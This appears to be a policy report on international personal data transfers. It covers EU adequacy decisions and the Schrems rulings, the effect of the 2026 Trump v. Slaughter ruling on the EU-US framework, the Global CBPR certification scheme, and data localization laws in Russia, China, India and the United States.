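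Brazil has had a general privacy law since 2018 and an independent authority since 2022. The Commission published a draft decision in September 2025, and the Board gave its opinion on 4 November, according to *EU - Brazil adequacy decisions* by the law firm Kennedys. The Commission adopted the decision on 26 January 2026. Brazil recognised the EU in return, and the combined area has about 670 million consumers, according to eucrim's *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*.

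The Brazilian decision shows how far another country's law can differ from the EU's. The Commission accepted Brazil's protection even though Brazil sets a shorter deadline for answering people's requests and lets children consent to the use of their data at a younger age. The text of Brazil's privacy law excludes data that the state uses exclusively for national defence or criminal investigations, but Brazil's Federal Supreme Court has ruled that the law's main principles cover all use of personal data by public authorities, including intelligence work. The Commission counted these rulings as part of the protection.

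The Board was more hesitant. It worried that organisations could withhold information from people by citing "commercial and industrial secrecy", the National Law Review reports, and wanted clearer rules on sending European data from Brazil to other countries. It asked the Commission to monitor how the secrecy exception affects people's rights.

### Why the court struck down two American arrangements

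The United States has no general federal privacy law that the Commission could compare with the EU's, so the two sides created special schemes. American companies join by publicly promising to follow a list of privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks its promise. The Commission approved the first of these schemes, Safe Harbor, in 2000.

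In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively American intelligence agencies collected personal data. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook's transfers of user data to the United States. He argued that the data could not be adequately protected there if the agencies had such wide access to it. The case reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in October 2015.

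The ruling, usually called *Schrems I*, set the test of essential equivalence. It also required the Commission to check a country's practice as well as its laws, and to keep checking. National authorities must investigate complaints about an adequacy decision, but only the Court of Justice can annul one. The court annulled Safe Harbor on the fairly technical ground that the Commission had never explicitly stated that the United States ensured adequate protection. But it also held that a complete lack of legal redress violates the essence of the right to an effective remedy, so a new agreement would have to deal with surveillance.

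Many companies switched to standard contractual clauses. The Irish authority doubted that this solved anything, because American agencies could obtain the data whichever legal document a company had relied on to send it. It took the matter to an Irish court, which referred it to the Court of Justice. Meanwhile, in 2016, the Commission approved a second scheme, Privacy Shield, which gave Europeans an ombudsperson in the US government to handle complaints about surveillance.

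In *Schrems II*, in July 2020, the court annulled Privacy Shield with immediate effect. Lynskey and colleagues describe two main defects in the arrangement. American law set no clear limits on the power to run surveillance programmes for foreign intelligence, whereas EU law allows interference with privacy only as far as strictly necessary. Europeans also had no effective way to challenge the surveillance in American courts. The ombudsperson did not make up for this, because the court doubted that the office was independent enough or could bind the intelligence agencies. The court upheld the standard contractual clauses, on condition that exporters check the law of the destination country.

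| Scheme | In force | Protection against surveillance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000–2015 | Companies' promises gave way to national security, with no legal redress for Europeans | Annulled in *Schrems I* |
| Privacy Shield | 2016–2020 | An ombudsperson handled complaints | Annulled in *Schrems II* |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since 2023 | An executive order limits collection, and a review body hears complaints | Upheld by the EU's General Court in 2025, with an appeal pending |

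Both rulings depended on what the American state could do with the data, rather than on the privacy principles that companies had promised to follow. Companies could not settle this disagreement between the two sides, but regulators still acted against them. Chander and Schwartz's *Privacy and/or Trade* (2023) recounts that authorities in Austria and France found that Google Analytics, a tool for measuring website traffic, broke data protection law because it sent personal data to the United States. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend its transfers within five months.

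Meta avoided the suspension when the Commission approved a third scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, that July. President Biden had signed an executive order that limited intelligence agencies to collecting what is necessary and proportionate. His administration also created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. Despite its name, the court is part of the US Department of Justice. In 2024 the Commission reviewed the framework and concluded that American authorities had put all its elements in place, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*. The European Data Protection Board still wanted to know how the new limits had changed the agencies' daily work. It also objected that the agencies could collect data in bulk without prior independent approval.

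Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, made similar objections when he asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent and that the safeguards on bulk collection were too weak. *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (Wery, 2025) reports that the General Court rejected his challenge on 3 September 2025. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which ranks above the General Court and had not ruled by late November 2026.

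### The American regulator loses its protection

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without cause. Previously, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The case did not concern Europe, but by the next day LawFuel's *US Supreme Court FTC Ruling Raises Fresh Threat to EU–US Data Transfers* (2026) was reporting renewed doubts about the framework.

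In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, the privacy group noyb argued that a country with essentially equivalent protection must have an independent data protection authority, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires one. The Commission relied on the FTC to fill that role, but the FTC is no longer independent of the president. noyb concluded that the framework no longer had a basis and asked the Commission to withdraw it in an orderly way. It added that the Data Protection Review Court is independent only under an executive order, which a president can change at any time.

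noyb counted 259 places in which the Commission's decision relies on the FTC. That number says little about how many of them depend on the FTC's independence. But the European Data Protection Board, which unlike noyb does not campaign or bring lawsuits against the framework, was worried too. In July it asked the Commission to review the framework, and it pointed to the passages on the FTC's independence and the old limits on removing commissioners.

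Officials from both sides replied at a conference in November (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, said the FTC still had the power and the obligation to enforce companies' promises. He added that few complaints should reach it. A European first complains to the company, and can then turn to an independent dispute service and to binding arbitration. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data, and did not affect tools such as standard contractual clauses. She said the matter was under "ongoing assessment".

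Greenstein's reply is only partial, because the GDPR's test covers whether a country's authority is independent as well as whether it functions effectively, and he dealt mainly with the second point. An agency can keep enforcing the law against most companies and still hesitate over one whose owner is close to the president. Klingvall was right that the ruling does not directly affect the surveillance problems that brought down the earlier schemes, but it could still matter for surveillance if the same view of presidential power weakens the Data Protection Review Court. Standard contractual clauses are a limited alternative, because companies that fell back on them after Safe Harbor faced the same surveillance law.

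noyb went too far when it said that the framework had "just collapsed". The adequacy decision remains in force until the Commission withdraws it or the Court of Justice annuls it, and more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge based on *Slaughter* and on possible political conflicts of interest, but he had not filed it by 19 November. Latombe brought his case before the American ruling, so the judgment on his appeal may not settle the question of the FTC.

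The American cases suggest that the EU finds it easier to accept a different legal form than to overlook a lack of trust in another country's institutions. It let Brazil use court rulings where the EU uses statutes, and it let Japan add rules for European data alone, but promises by American companies could not make up for weak limits on surveillance. Trust also has to last. In June 2026, a ruling about the president's power over officials put the whole American framework in doubt, even though its privacy principles had not changed. A government that accepted another country's approval of AI systems would run a similar risk.

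### Does the EU hold everyone to the same standard?

Some American critics thought *Schrems II* hypocritical. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, accused the court of "judicial imperialism". According to Lynskey and colleagues, the scholars Kenneth Propp and Peter Swire objected that the court judged the United States by an ideal standard drawn from EU law, while the EU does not supervise its member states' intelligence agencies in the same way. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, yet data flows freely between them because EU law presumes that they all protect it well.

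Belgium's laws on keeping communications records offer some evidence for and against the charge. They require phone and internet companies to store data on who contacted whom, when and from where. Two earlier versions were struck down after Court of Justice rulings in 2014 and 2020 (Berthélémy and Lund, 2026, *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*). Belgium passed a third in 2022. In September 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, found that several of the new rules also break EU law. He objected that the law covers a very broad set of data without properly separating the categories, and that it leaves companies too much discretion over what to store (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026, *Retention of electronic communications data*).

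So the court does hold member states to strict limits on surveillance, at least when they order companies to store data. But Belgium lost only the offending laws and went on exchanging personal data with the rest of the EU, while the United States twice lost its whole data-transfer arrangement. The Advocate General also suggested that a state could order the storage of everyone's data under strict technical conditions. If the court agrees, member states will gain some freedom, and the standard for foreign countries may become a little easier to meet.

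A separate complaint concerns countries outside the EU. In 2001 the Board's predecessor criticised Canada for having no specific protection for sensitive data and too few limits on sending data onward. Lynskey and colleagues found that these gaps remained in 2024, when the Commission confirmed that Canada's protection was adequate under the stricter test of essential equivalence. They also expected trouble over a 2025 British law that lets companies use personal data for listed purposes, such as public security, without first weighing the individual's interests, which the GDPR would require them to do. The Commission renewed its adequacy decision for the UK in December 2025.

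The Commission may have good reasons to be lenient with close partners, and it looks at each country's system as a whole. The Court of Justice has been stricter, but it can rule only on decisions that someone challenges, as Schrems did with the American ones. A country's treatment may therefore depend partly on whether someone is determined enough to challenge the decision about it.

The decision may also depend on what a country's government knows to ask for. Commission officials told Saluste that they could combine several legal tools when a country's own law was not enough, as they had for the United States. Saluste concludes that other countries could use this option. But the GDPR does not make the option obvious, and the Commission has discussed it, to a limited extent, only with countries that have held adequacy talks with the EU. If the Commission did not consider or offer such alternatives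 to some countries, it could breach the non-discrimination rules in the World Trade Organization's agreement on services. By April 2025, neither the EU nor any other WTO member had notified the organisation of its adequacy decisions, so governments had little chance to compare the terms.

### A slow process and a moving standard

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows* calls the approval process long and opaque, and the standard hard for many countries to meet. Poorer countries have fared particularly badly. No African country had an adequacy decision in July, when the European Commission (2026) reported progress towards one for Kenya.

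Other governments have copied the method. Chander and Schwartz found that 61 countries outside the EU had created their own adequacy tests, which differ from one another. If the EU and those 61 countries all assessed one another, they would need 62 × 61 = 3,782 decisions. Nobody expects them to do so, but even a small share of those decisions would take years. Chander and Schwartz argue that large companies can cope with the differing rules, while small companies and those in poorer countries struggle to sell services abroad. They propose a global privacy treaty within the World Trade Organization.

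The standard can also change after a country has met it. *Schrems I* raised it in 2015 for countries that the Commission had approved years earlier. The proposed reforms of the GDPR could lower it in places. For example, the Commission wants to narrow the definition of personal data, although EU governments prefer to keep the existing one. The Commission approved Brazil partly because its concept of personal data corresponds to the GDPR's. If the EU narrowed its definition, Brazil would probably pass even more easily, but Brazilian companies would have duties that their European competitors no longer had.

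Reforming the GDPR would not remove the hardest parts of the test. The court relied on the Charter of Fundamental Rights in its rulings about surveillance and redress, and the Charter also requires an independent authority. As Schrems points out, the member states could drop that requirement only by unanimously changing the EU's treaties. Countries that find the process too slow or uncertain have begun to look for additional routes. Canada, Japan, South Korea and the UK all have adequacy decisions and have also joined the Global CBPR Forum, which certifies individual companies.

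## Can certifying companies bridge countries whose laws differ?

Before the EU approves data transfers to a country, it examines the country's whole legal system, including the powers of its intelligence agencies. To join the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), a government has to show only that it can enforce one list of requirements, currently 50, against companies that volunteer to follow them, though all existing members must agree to admit it. A company in one member country should then be able to trust a certified company in another without studying that country's laws.

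An approved body called an accountability agent checks the companies. Most agents are private organisations, but some are public. Under the Global CBPR Forum's *Policies, Rules and Guidelines* (2024), a new agent needs the approval of every member and must reapply after one year and then every two years. A public regulator backs up the agent and can act under its own country's law against a certified company that breaks the rules.

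CBPR does not require a country's privacy regulator to be independent of its government. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Comparative analysis of core elements of GDPR certification* (2024), which compares CBPR with the EU's planned certificates, gives the Forum's definition of a regulator as "any public body" that enforces privacy law and can investigate or bring proceedings. The American ruling on the FTC, which put the EU-US framework in doubt, should therefore not affect American membership of CBPR.

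### One company's certificate

Suppose a company in Singapore manages loyalty programmes for hotels in Tokyo, Toronto and Munich, and wants a certificate. It should use an agent that operates where it is based, and Singapore has only one, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The company fills in a questionnaire about how it collects, uses and protects guests' data. The agent confidentially checks the answers against the requirements and can ask for more documents. If the company passes, it publicly promises to follow the requirements, and the Forum lists it in an online directory with the certificate's expiry date and contacts for complaints.

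A guest with a complaint goes first to the company, then to the agent and finally to Singapore's regulator. If the guest lives in Tokyo, Japan's regulator can ask Singapore's for help, but Singapore's may decline.

The certificate is most useful for the Tokyo hotel. Japanese law normally requires the hotel to get a guest's consent before sending their data abroad. The hotel doesn't need that consent if the recipient holds a certificate under an international framework, although the ordinary rules on sharing data still apply. Japan's regulator has added the global version of CBPR to its guidelines as a valid way to transfer data, according to Baker McKenzie's *Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026).

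The Toronto hotel may find the certificate reassuring, but the Forum does not name Canada among the governments that accept it as a legal basis for transfers. The Munich hotel cannot use it, because the GDPR recognises only certificates approved under its own rules. The hotel would probably sign standard contractual clauses instead.

The certificate also does not excuse the Singaporean company from any country's privacy law. The agent verifies only the CBPR requirements, and stricter national rules still apply in full.

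The Global CBPR Forum has ten members, according to *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR)*, a page by Japan's economy ministry, METI. Bermuda, Mauritius, Nigeria and the UK are non-voting associates. The Forum's *Accountability Agents* lists nine agents, five of them in the United States. Half of the members have no agent. The Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026) lists three members and one associate, Bermuda, as accepting the certificate for transfers abroad.

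| Member | Can companies based there get a certificate? | Does the Forum name it as accepting certificates for transfers? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea, Chinese Taipei (Taiwan), United States | Yes | No |
| Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own privacy law | No | Yes |
| Australia, Canada, Mexico, Philippines | No | No |

Japan and Singapore are the only members where the scheme both certifies companies and makes it easier for them to transfer data abroad. Accepting the certification would matter less in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law. But by this count, four other governments have joined even though the scheme neither certifies their companies nor eases their data transfers.

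### From APEC to a global forum

APEC's governments endorsed CBPR in 2011, but it started slowly. Japan joined in 2014 and gained an approved agent in January 2016, and its first certificate followed that December. Only APEC economies could take part. In April 2022 seven of the nine participants announced a separate forum that would admit members from outside APEC (Global CBPR Forum, *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Declaration*, 2022). The other two, Australia and Mexico, joined later. The new forum's certificates became available on 2 June 2025, and the Dubai centre became its first member from outside APEC that October.

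In *Global CBPRs* (2022), Greenleaf asked whether the project was "a recipe for failure" and described it as the APEC system re-packaged with few changes to its rules. He was right about the content, because the new forum started with the same 50 requirements.

### How many companies joined

Just over 60 companies held a certificate in March 2023, twelve years after APEC endorsed the system. The global version started with about 100, and the Global CBPR Forum reports growth of 30% in the first nine months, which would make about 130 by March 2026. The Forum's *FAQs* (2024) had said that companies with an APEC certificate would keep their status automatically, so the starting figure does not reflect a surge of new interest.

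The EU-US framework has more than 3,700 participants, nearly 30 times as many as CBPR, even though only American companies can join. The comparison is a little unfair to CBPR, because a single certificate can cover a whole corporate group, and the first 100 or so certificates covered more than 2,000 entities. The EU-US framework is also easier to join, because CBPR requires an outside review. But joining also gives American companies a definite benefit, because they can receive personal data from anywhere in the EU without extra contracts.

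The Forum's annual report gives no totals by country. METI listed only four certified companies in Japan in June 2025, including the payment services PayPay and Paidy. Japanese law accepts the certificate, but only the foreign recipient needs one, so Japan's acceptance gives companies in Singapore or California more reason to apply than it gives companies in Tokyo.

The Global CBPR Forum's *Annual Work Program* (2026) sets a goal of 50% more certified companies by April 2027, which would bring the total to roughly 200. The program describes its goals as "voluntary and non-binding".

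### Why companies stayed away

The APEC Business Advisory Council commissioned a study of the low uptake of APEC's Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR). Latch (2023), in *Industry Perspective*, reports on a survey, individual talks with companies and a closed-door discussion, but does not state how many companies answered the survey. Latch works for SGTech, a Singaporean technology trade association that wants the scheme to grow, and so had little reason to exaggerate companies' indifference to it.

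Just over half of respondents had heard of CBPR. Three-quarters said they had no difficulty moving personal data across borders, mostly because they could use contracts or binding corporate rules. A contract solves an immediate problem, while certification needs senior management's backing and can take a large, complex company up to six months. Some companies also feared that an accountability agent would be another body with power over them.

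Demand from customers varied. One company noticed more clients asking for CBPR, particularly in Japan and Singapore, while another gave up on the idea because almost none of its clients wanted it. Small companies had the least use for a certificate. A firm that helps clients get certified offered CBPR bundled with the local privacy mark, and its smaller clients put the local mark first.

The companies repeatedly raised national law, saying they would be more likely to apply if a certificate counted as proof of compliance with at least part of a country's privacy law. As things stood, they would pay for certification and still have to meet every domestic rule. They also said the certificate would be worth more if more countries took part. This makes it hard for the scheme to start growing, because each company has a reason to wait for others, and governments have little reason to adapt their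 laws to a certificate that so few companies hold.

### Are the requirements moving towards Europe's?

In March 2026 the Global CBPR Forum published a revised list of 57 requirements, of which seven are new and three are rewritten. Companies that first apply for or renew a certificate from 1 April 2027 must meet the new list, so a company that renews shortly before that date can follow the old one until its next renewal.

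In 2024, the G7 regulators compared the old CBPR requirements with the EU's guidelines for certificates that would allow transfers out of Europe. Readers can use this comparison to see which gaps the revision closes.

| Matter | EU guidelines for certification | CBPR's 50 requirements | Announced change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Companies may use it only under listed exceptions | No separate category | More accountability for sensitive and children's data |
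| Data breaches | Companies tell the regulator, and the people affected if the risk is high | No duty to tell either | Companies need a process for telling the people affected |
| Storage | No longer than necessary | No limit | None |
| Automated decisions | Allowed with safeguards, such as human review | No rule | None |
| Government demands for data | Companies inform the exporter and challenge the demand if necessary | Companies need a procedure for responding | None |
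| Individuals' access to courts | They can sue in Europe | Depends on national law | None |

The revision also obliges companies to assess risks, keep records of how they use data and let people refuse direct marketing. The Forum has also added a weaker version of the GDPR's rule on withdrawing consent. It lets people withdraw consent once the company no longer needs the data for the purpose they agreed to, whereas the GDPR lets them withdraw it at any time.

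The minimum standard is rising, mostly in matters that a company can handle by itself. The remaining gaps include government access to data and the right to go to court, which mattered most when the EU's top court struck down two data-transfer arrangements with the United States. Adding requirements for companies will not close these gaps, because they depend on the laws of the participating countries.

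Europe's stricter standard also had an uptake problem. When the G7 regulators made their comparison in early 2024, the EU had not yet approved any certification scheme for data transfers.

### Why a certificate is not enough for European data in Japan

Japan takes part in CBPR and also has an EU adequacy decision, and the two conflict. As with the Munich engineer's personnel file, a company in Japan cannot rely on a CBPR certificate to send European data onward, because the extra rules annexed to the European Commission's decision do not allow it. So if the Tokyo hotel wants to pass its whole guest list to the loyalty company in Singapore, it has to treat any records from the Munich hotel separately.

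Proteus-Cyber's *Restrictions on onward transfers* reproduces the Commission's two reasons for not accepting CBPR certification as a basis for sending European data onward from Japan. CBPR does not bind the sender and recipient to each other, and its protections are "clearly of a lower level" than those of Japanese law combined with the extra rules. Accepting the certificate would also have let companies route European data through Japan under a scheme that the EU does not recognise.

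A Japanese company could easily miss this exception. The European Commission noted in its *Annexes to COM(2023)275* (2023), part of its first review of the decision, that Japan's guidelines on international transfers could be clearer about the exclusion of CBPR. The Japanese regulator has since added the global certificate to its guidelines. The 2019 decision excludes the older APEC version by name, but the extra rule would exclude the global one for the same reason, since the rule requires a contract or another binding arrangement unless the person gives informed consent.

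The March 2026 revision may weaken the Commission's second objection somewhat, but it does not affect the first. Even the EU's own transfer certificates would need an accompanying contract or similar commitment that individuals could enforce in European courts. The Tokyo hotel could sign such a contract with the Singaporean company. The certificate might speed up negotiations, as some companies told Latch, but the contract would provide the legal protection.

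### What the common minimum has changed

Defenders of CBPR think critics judge it by the wrong standard. Lori Baker, a data protection official at the Dubai centre, points out in *What makes the Global CBPR Forum an attractive data transfer framework* that signing standard contractual clauses does not stop a company from breaking them, and that the EU has approved few countries in 30 years. Baker recommends CBPR's requirements to companies building a privacy programme from scratch. CIPL (2023), a think tank that supports the scheme, adds that a certificate can cover transfers between unrelated companies, whereas binding corporate rules work only within a group.

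These are real advantages, especially for a company in a country with a weak privacy law. But Baker concedes that only "a handful" of organisations have certificates. It is unclear whether even those organisations treat personal data better than others. *From APEC to Global* notes that scholars have rarely studied how well the APEC system worked.

The EU's method has had a more visible effect on the law. In both Japan and South Korea, one of the extra rules for European data has become part of the general law. In Japan, this means everyone can now see and correct their data even if it is due for deletion within six months. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023) says the adequacy decision helped bring the Japanese and EU systems closer. Governments may also have to amend their laws to join CBPR, but only to make the common requirements enforceable.

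Governments could join CBPR easily because each could endorse the common minimum and keep its own law. This is also CBPR's main weakness, since most certified companies still have to comply with every country's rules separately. A voluntary standard for AI models that left national laws in place could likewise gain many signatures and make little difference to developers or users. It would matter more if governments accepted a certificate in place of some of their own checks, as Japan does for data transfers, but they would have to trust the standard enough to give up those checks.

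The Dubai centre has already approved the CBPR framework for certifying commercial AI systems that process high-risk personal data. The framework's requirements were written for data handling and leave out most of what a behaviour specification covers.

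## Why do some countries require personal data to stay at home?

Data localization laws keep personal data at home or limit its export, whereas adequacy decisions and certificates make it easier for companies to send it abroad. Governments give many reasons for localization laws, from tax inspections to foreign spies, and some leave more room for negotiation than others.

| Form | Example | Can the data leave the country? |
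|---|---|---|
| A copy must stay at home | Swedish businesses keep their accounting records in Sweden for seven years | Yes, as a further copy |
| The data must stay only at home | Payment companies in India store payment data there | Generally not |
| Exports must meet conditions | Companies in China need official clearance for large exports of personal data | Yes, once the company meets the conditions |
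| No exports to named countries | American companies may not sell bulk health data to buyers in China | Yes, to most other countries |

These forms suit different purposes. A copy at home lets domestic officials inspect the data, but a foreign intelligence agency can still read the copy abroad. A ban on exports to named countries may hinder that agency, but it gives the domestic police no new access. The form of a law is therefore some evidence of its purpose, which is useful because official explanations can mislead. Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023) warn in *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* that a government may cite cybersecurity when its real aim is to protect domestic companies.

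### Russia, China, India and the United States

A fitness app that records names, heart rates and running routes in Moscow, Shanghai, Delhi and Los Angeles would face a different rule in each city.

President Putin signed Russia's storage law in July 2014. It required internet services to keep Russian citizens' personal data in databases on Russian territory, with a few exceptions, such as processing under international treaties. Richter (2014), in *Personal data to be stored in Russia only*, expected it to affect foreign social networks, email services and travel booking sites first. Since 1 July 2025, the law has instead prohibited anyone who collects Russians' data from using a database outside Russia to record, store or retrieve it, according to the law firm EPAM's *Localisation of Personal Data and Special Categories of Data Subjects* (2025). The old wording applied only to "operators",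 the organisations in charge of the data.

EPAM warned that the authorities might treat this as an almost complete ban on foreign servers. Two other law firms read it more narrowly. ALRUD noted that the rules on sending data abroad had not changed, and Lidings concluded that a company that first recorded the data in Russia could still process it abroad, for example by notifying the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, of the transfer. On that reading, the fitness app must first enter a Moscow user's details in a Russian database and can then copy them to California. All three firms wrote before the new wording took effect, so they were predicting how officials would apply it.

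China requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store personal data in the country and to pass a government security assessment before exporting any. Other companies have three routes for sending data abroad, depending on how much they send. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) reset the thresholds, and Deloitte's *Regulations on Promoting and Regulating the Cross-border Data Flow* lists them in a table. The third route, certification, opened on 1 January 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review*, 2026).

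| What a company has sent abroad since 1 January | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Non-sensitive data on up to 100,000 people | None of the three routes |
| Non-sensitive data on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract with the recipient, or a certificate |
| Non-sensitive data on more than 1 million people, or sensitive data on more than 10,000 | A security assessment |
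| Any "important data", such as data that could endanger national security or social stability | A security assessment |

Mondaq's *China Finalizes Certification Route for Cross-Border Data Transfer* points out that the smallest exporters must still follow the general privacy law, including its rules on consent. Heart rates are sensitive data, so the app would need an assessment once it had sent those of more than 10,000 users to California. The company assesses the risks itself and then applies through the provincial regulator. Under rules from 2022, the Cyberspace Administration considers the danger to national security, the need for the transfer and the level of protection in the receiving country. It can also consider anything else it thinks necessary, which makes the result hard to predict.

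By contrast, India's 2023 Digital Personal Data Protection Act lets organisations send personal data to any country unless the government has restricted transfers there (Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026*, 2026). But the government has kept wide powers to limit transfers. Rules issued in November 2025 let it name categories of personal data that "significant data fiduciaries", mostly large holders of data, must keep in India along with the related traffic data (Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued Digital Personal Data Protection Rules*). The government can also restrict companies from making data available to a foreign state, and an older rule still requires payment data to be stored in India. The new transfer rules take effect on 13 May 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force*.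 The app will be able to send its Delhi users' heart rates to California, but the government could stop it by official notice, without a new act of parliament.

The American rule comes from a government that officially supports open data flows across borders. President Biden ordered it in February 2024, and it has applied since 8 April 2025. The US Justice Department listed six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule covers six kinds of sensitive data about Americans above set thresholds: 100 people for genomic data, 1,000 people for biometric data such as fingerprints, 1,000 devices for precise location, 10,000 people for health or financial data, and 100,000 people for certain identifiers, such as social security numbers. Anonymised and encrypted data count too.

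American companies may not sell such data to buyers in the six countries or give them access to bulk genomic data. They may hire suppliers or staff there, or accept certain investments, if they follow security requirements such as encryption and masking. The fitness app could not sell the running routes of 2,000 Los Angeles users to a data broker in Shanghai. It would need those precautions to let a contractor in Beijing maintain its database, even if the server were in Ohio. If it sold the routes to a German broker, the contract would have to forbid resale to a country of concern. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. The rule exempts much ordinary business, including banking, telecommunications and routine dealings between an American company and its foreign subsidiaries.

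The White House's *Executive Order 14117* (2024) states that it does not create "generalized data localization requirements", meaning a duty to store data in the United States. The Justice Department's *Data Security* describes the resulting rules as "effectively export controls". They still limit where personal data may go, and they resemble China's rules. China requires more paperwork to export non-sensitive data on more than 100,000 people, and an assessment to export sensitive data on more than 10,000. The American rules use the same thresholds, 100,000 people for identifiers and 10,000 for health data. The main difference is that China controls exports to every country, whereas the United States restricts access by six.

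Some democracies also require certain personal data to stay at home. Australia stores its national electronic health records within the country and allows access from abroad only in listed cases, such as when a patient is travelling. The Canadian province of New Brunswick has a similar rule for health data held by public bodies.

### What governments want from these laws

Access for domestic officials is the best documented motive. Some governments let data be stored abroad as long as their officials can get it, so they evidently care more about access than location. Denmark used to require businesses to store their accounts in the country unless they met conditions for keeping them abroad. In 2015 it replaced this rule with a requirement that Danish authorities be able to obtain the accounts without difficulty. Brazil lets banks use foreign data centres if its central bank has an information-sharing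 agreement with the supervisor there. Del Giovane and colleagues found 12 such access rules in force by 2022, most of them in OECD countries.

Russia's law is consistent with the same motive, though the evidence is less direct. It puts a first copy of the data within reach of Russian officials, including the police, and on the narrower reading it lets further copies go abroad. A law meant to hide Russians' data from American intelligence would not normally allow copies abroad.

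The stated purpose of the American rule is to protect against foreign surveillance. Biden's order warns that companies in the six countries may have to give data to their intelligence services, which could use it to blackmail officials or track dissidents. The EU has a related worry about American agencies, but it examines a country's whole legal system, while the United States lists adversaries. The American rule's design supports the stated motive, since it focuses on genomes, locations and similar data and leaves most trade alone. There is less evidence of actual harm. The Justice Department's fact sheet cites intelligence assessments and congressional reports, but describes no case in which one of the six governments bought Americans' data and used it against them.

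National security concerns go beyond surveillance of individuals. The American rule applies to location data from around listed government sites, no matter how few people it covers, because the data could reveal what happens there. China's category of "important data" also includes information that could harm the economy or public health. A definition this broad can cover real dangers, but officials can also stretch it to include almost any data they would prefer to keep in the country.

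Support for domestic industry is a harder motive to prove. ITIF (2021), an American think tank that opposes localization, reports that some policymakers in Europe and India openly call for localization as a form of protectionism. Payment companies told Del Giovane and colleagues that it could favour their local competitors. But most of the companies interviewed had headquarters in G7 countries and would gain from looser rules. A law can also help local firms without having been written for that purpose. By contrast, according to the National Law Review, China relaxed its data export rules in 2024 partly to keep foreign investors.

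The evidence on control of speech comes mainly from Russia, which adopted a law on foreign internet companies in 2021. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a company breaks the law, the authorities can ban it from advertising, remove it from search results, forbid it to collect Russians' personal data or send it abroad, and block its service. Restricting data thus became one of several ways to put pressure on a foreign platform. The government can use data rules to control speech, though this does not prove that it passed the 2014 storage law for that purpose. The American rule, by contrast, exempts personal communications and expressive material such as videos and publications.

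### How common localization is and what it costs

Del Giovane and colleagues at the OECD counted 96 localization measures in 40 countries by early 2023. About half dated from after 2015, and more than two-thirds required local storage and banned sending the data abroad. The researchers compiled the list from trade databases, their own searches and an earlier list by ITIF. Japan's government, which has promoted "data free flow with trust" in international talks since 2019, paid for the work. It therefore had an interest in showing that localization was spreading, but the count is based on identifiable laws.

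The count includes only explicit duties to store or process data at home, so neither the GDPR's conditions on transfers nor the later American rule would qualify. The count also gives a duty to keep accounting records at home the same weight as a ban on exporting all health data. The researchers do separate the measures by strictness, and 91% of the measures in countries outside the OECD banned exports, compared with 35% of those inside it. The non-OECD group includes democracies such as India and Brazil, so this is not a comparison of democracies with dictatorships.

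To assess the cost of these rules, *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (OECD/WTO, 2025) used a model of world trade to estimate what would happen if every country changed them. The report's acknowledgements name no outside funder.

| If all countries did this | Estimated change in world GDP |
|---|---|
| Removed their existing localization measures | +0.18% |
| Required local storage but let copies leave | Less than −0.1% |
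| Required local storage and banned exports of data in finance, telecommunications and IT services | −0.5% |
| Fully restricted data flows in every sector | −4.5% |

Existing data localization laws cost the world little by this estimate, although low-income countries could gain more than 1% of GDP if every country removed them. Restricting all data flows would cost far more. Removing every rule on data flows would also cut world GDP by nearly 1%, under the model's assumption that customers buy less from foreign companies they do not trust with their data.

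Those figures depend on weak data. The researchers estimated the effect of export restrictions on trade from an index of digital trade barriers, but they took the cost of local storage entirely from a 2022 survey of 85 businesses. On average, the businesses expected a local storage requirement to raise their data management costs by 16%, and a storage requirement combined with an export ban to raise them by 55%. The second average depends heavily on the roughly 8% of respondents who said that such a ban would stop them from operating in some markets. The researchers counted this as a cost increase of 500%, so those answers alone contribute about 0.08 × 500 = 40 of the 55 percentage points. The OECD and WTO present their results as scenarios rather than precise measurements, and the model leaves out benefits such as preventing espionage or helping tax investigations succeed.

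### Which differences governments could negotiate away

Regulators' need for access to data is the easiest concern to settle. If Danish tax inspectors can get a company's accounts from a server in Ireland, Denmark loses little by letting the company keep them there. Such arrangements depend on the company or the foreign government cooperating, so they work best between countries on good terms.

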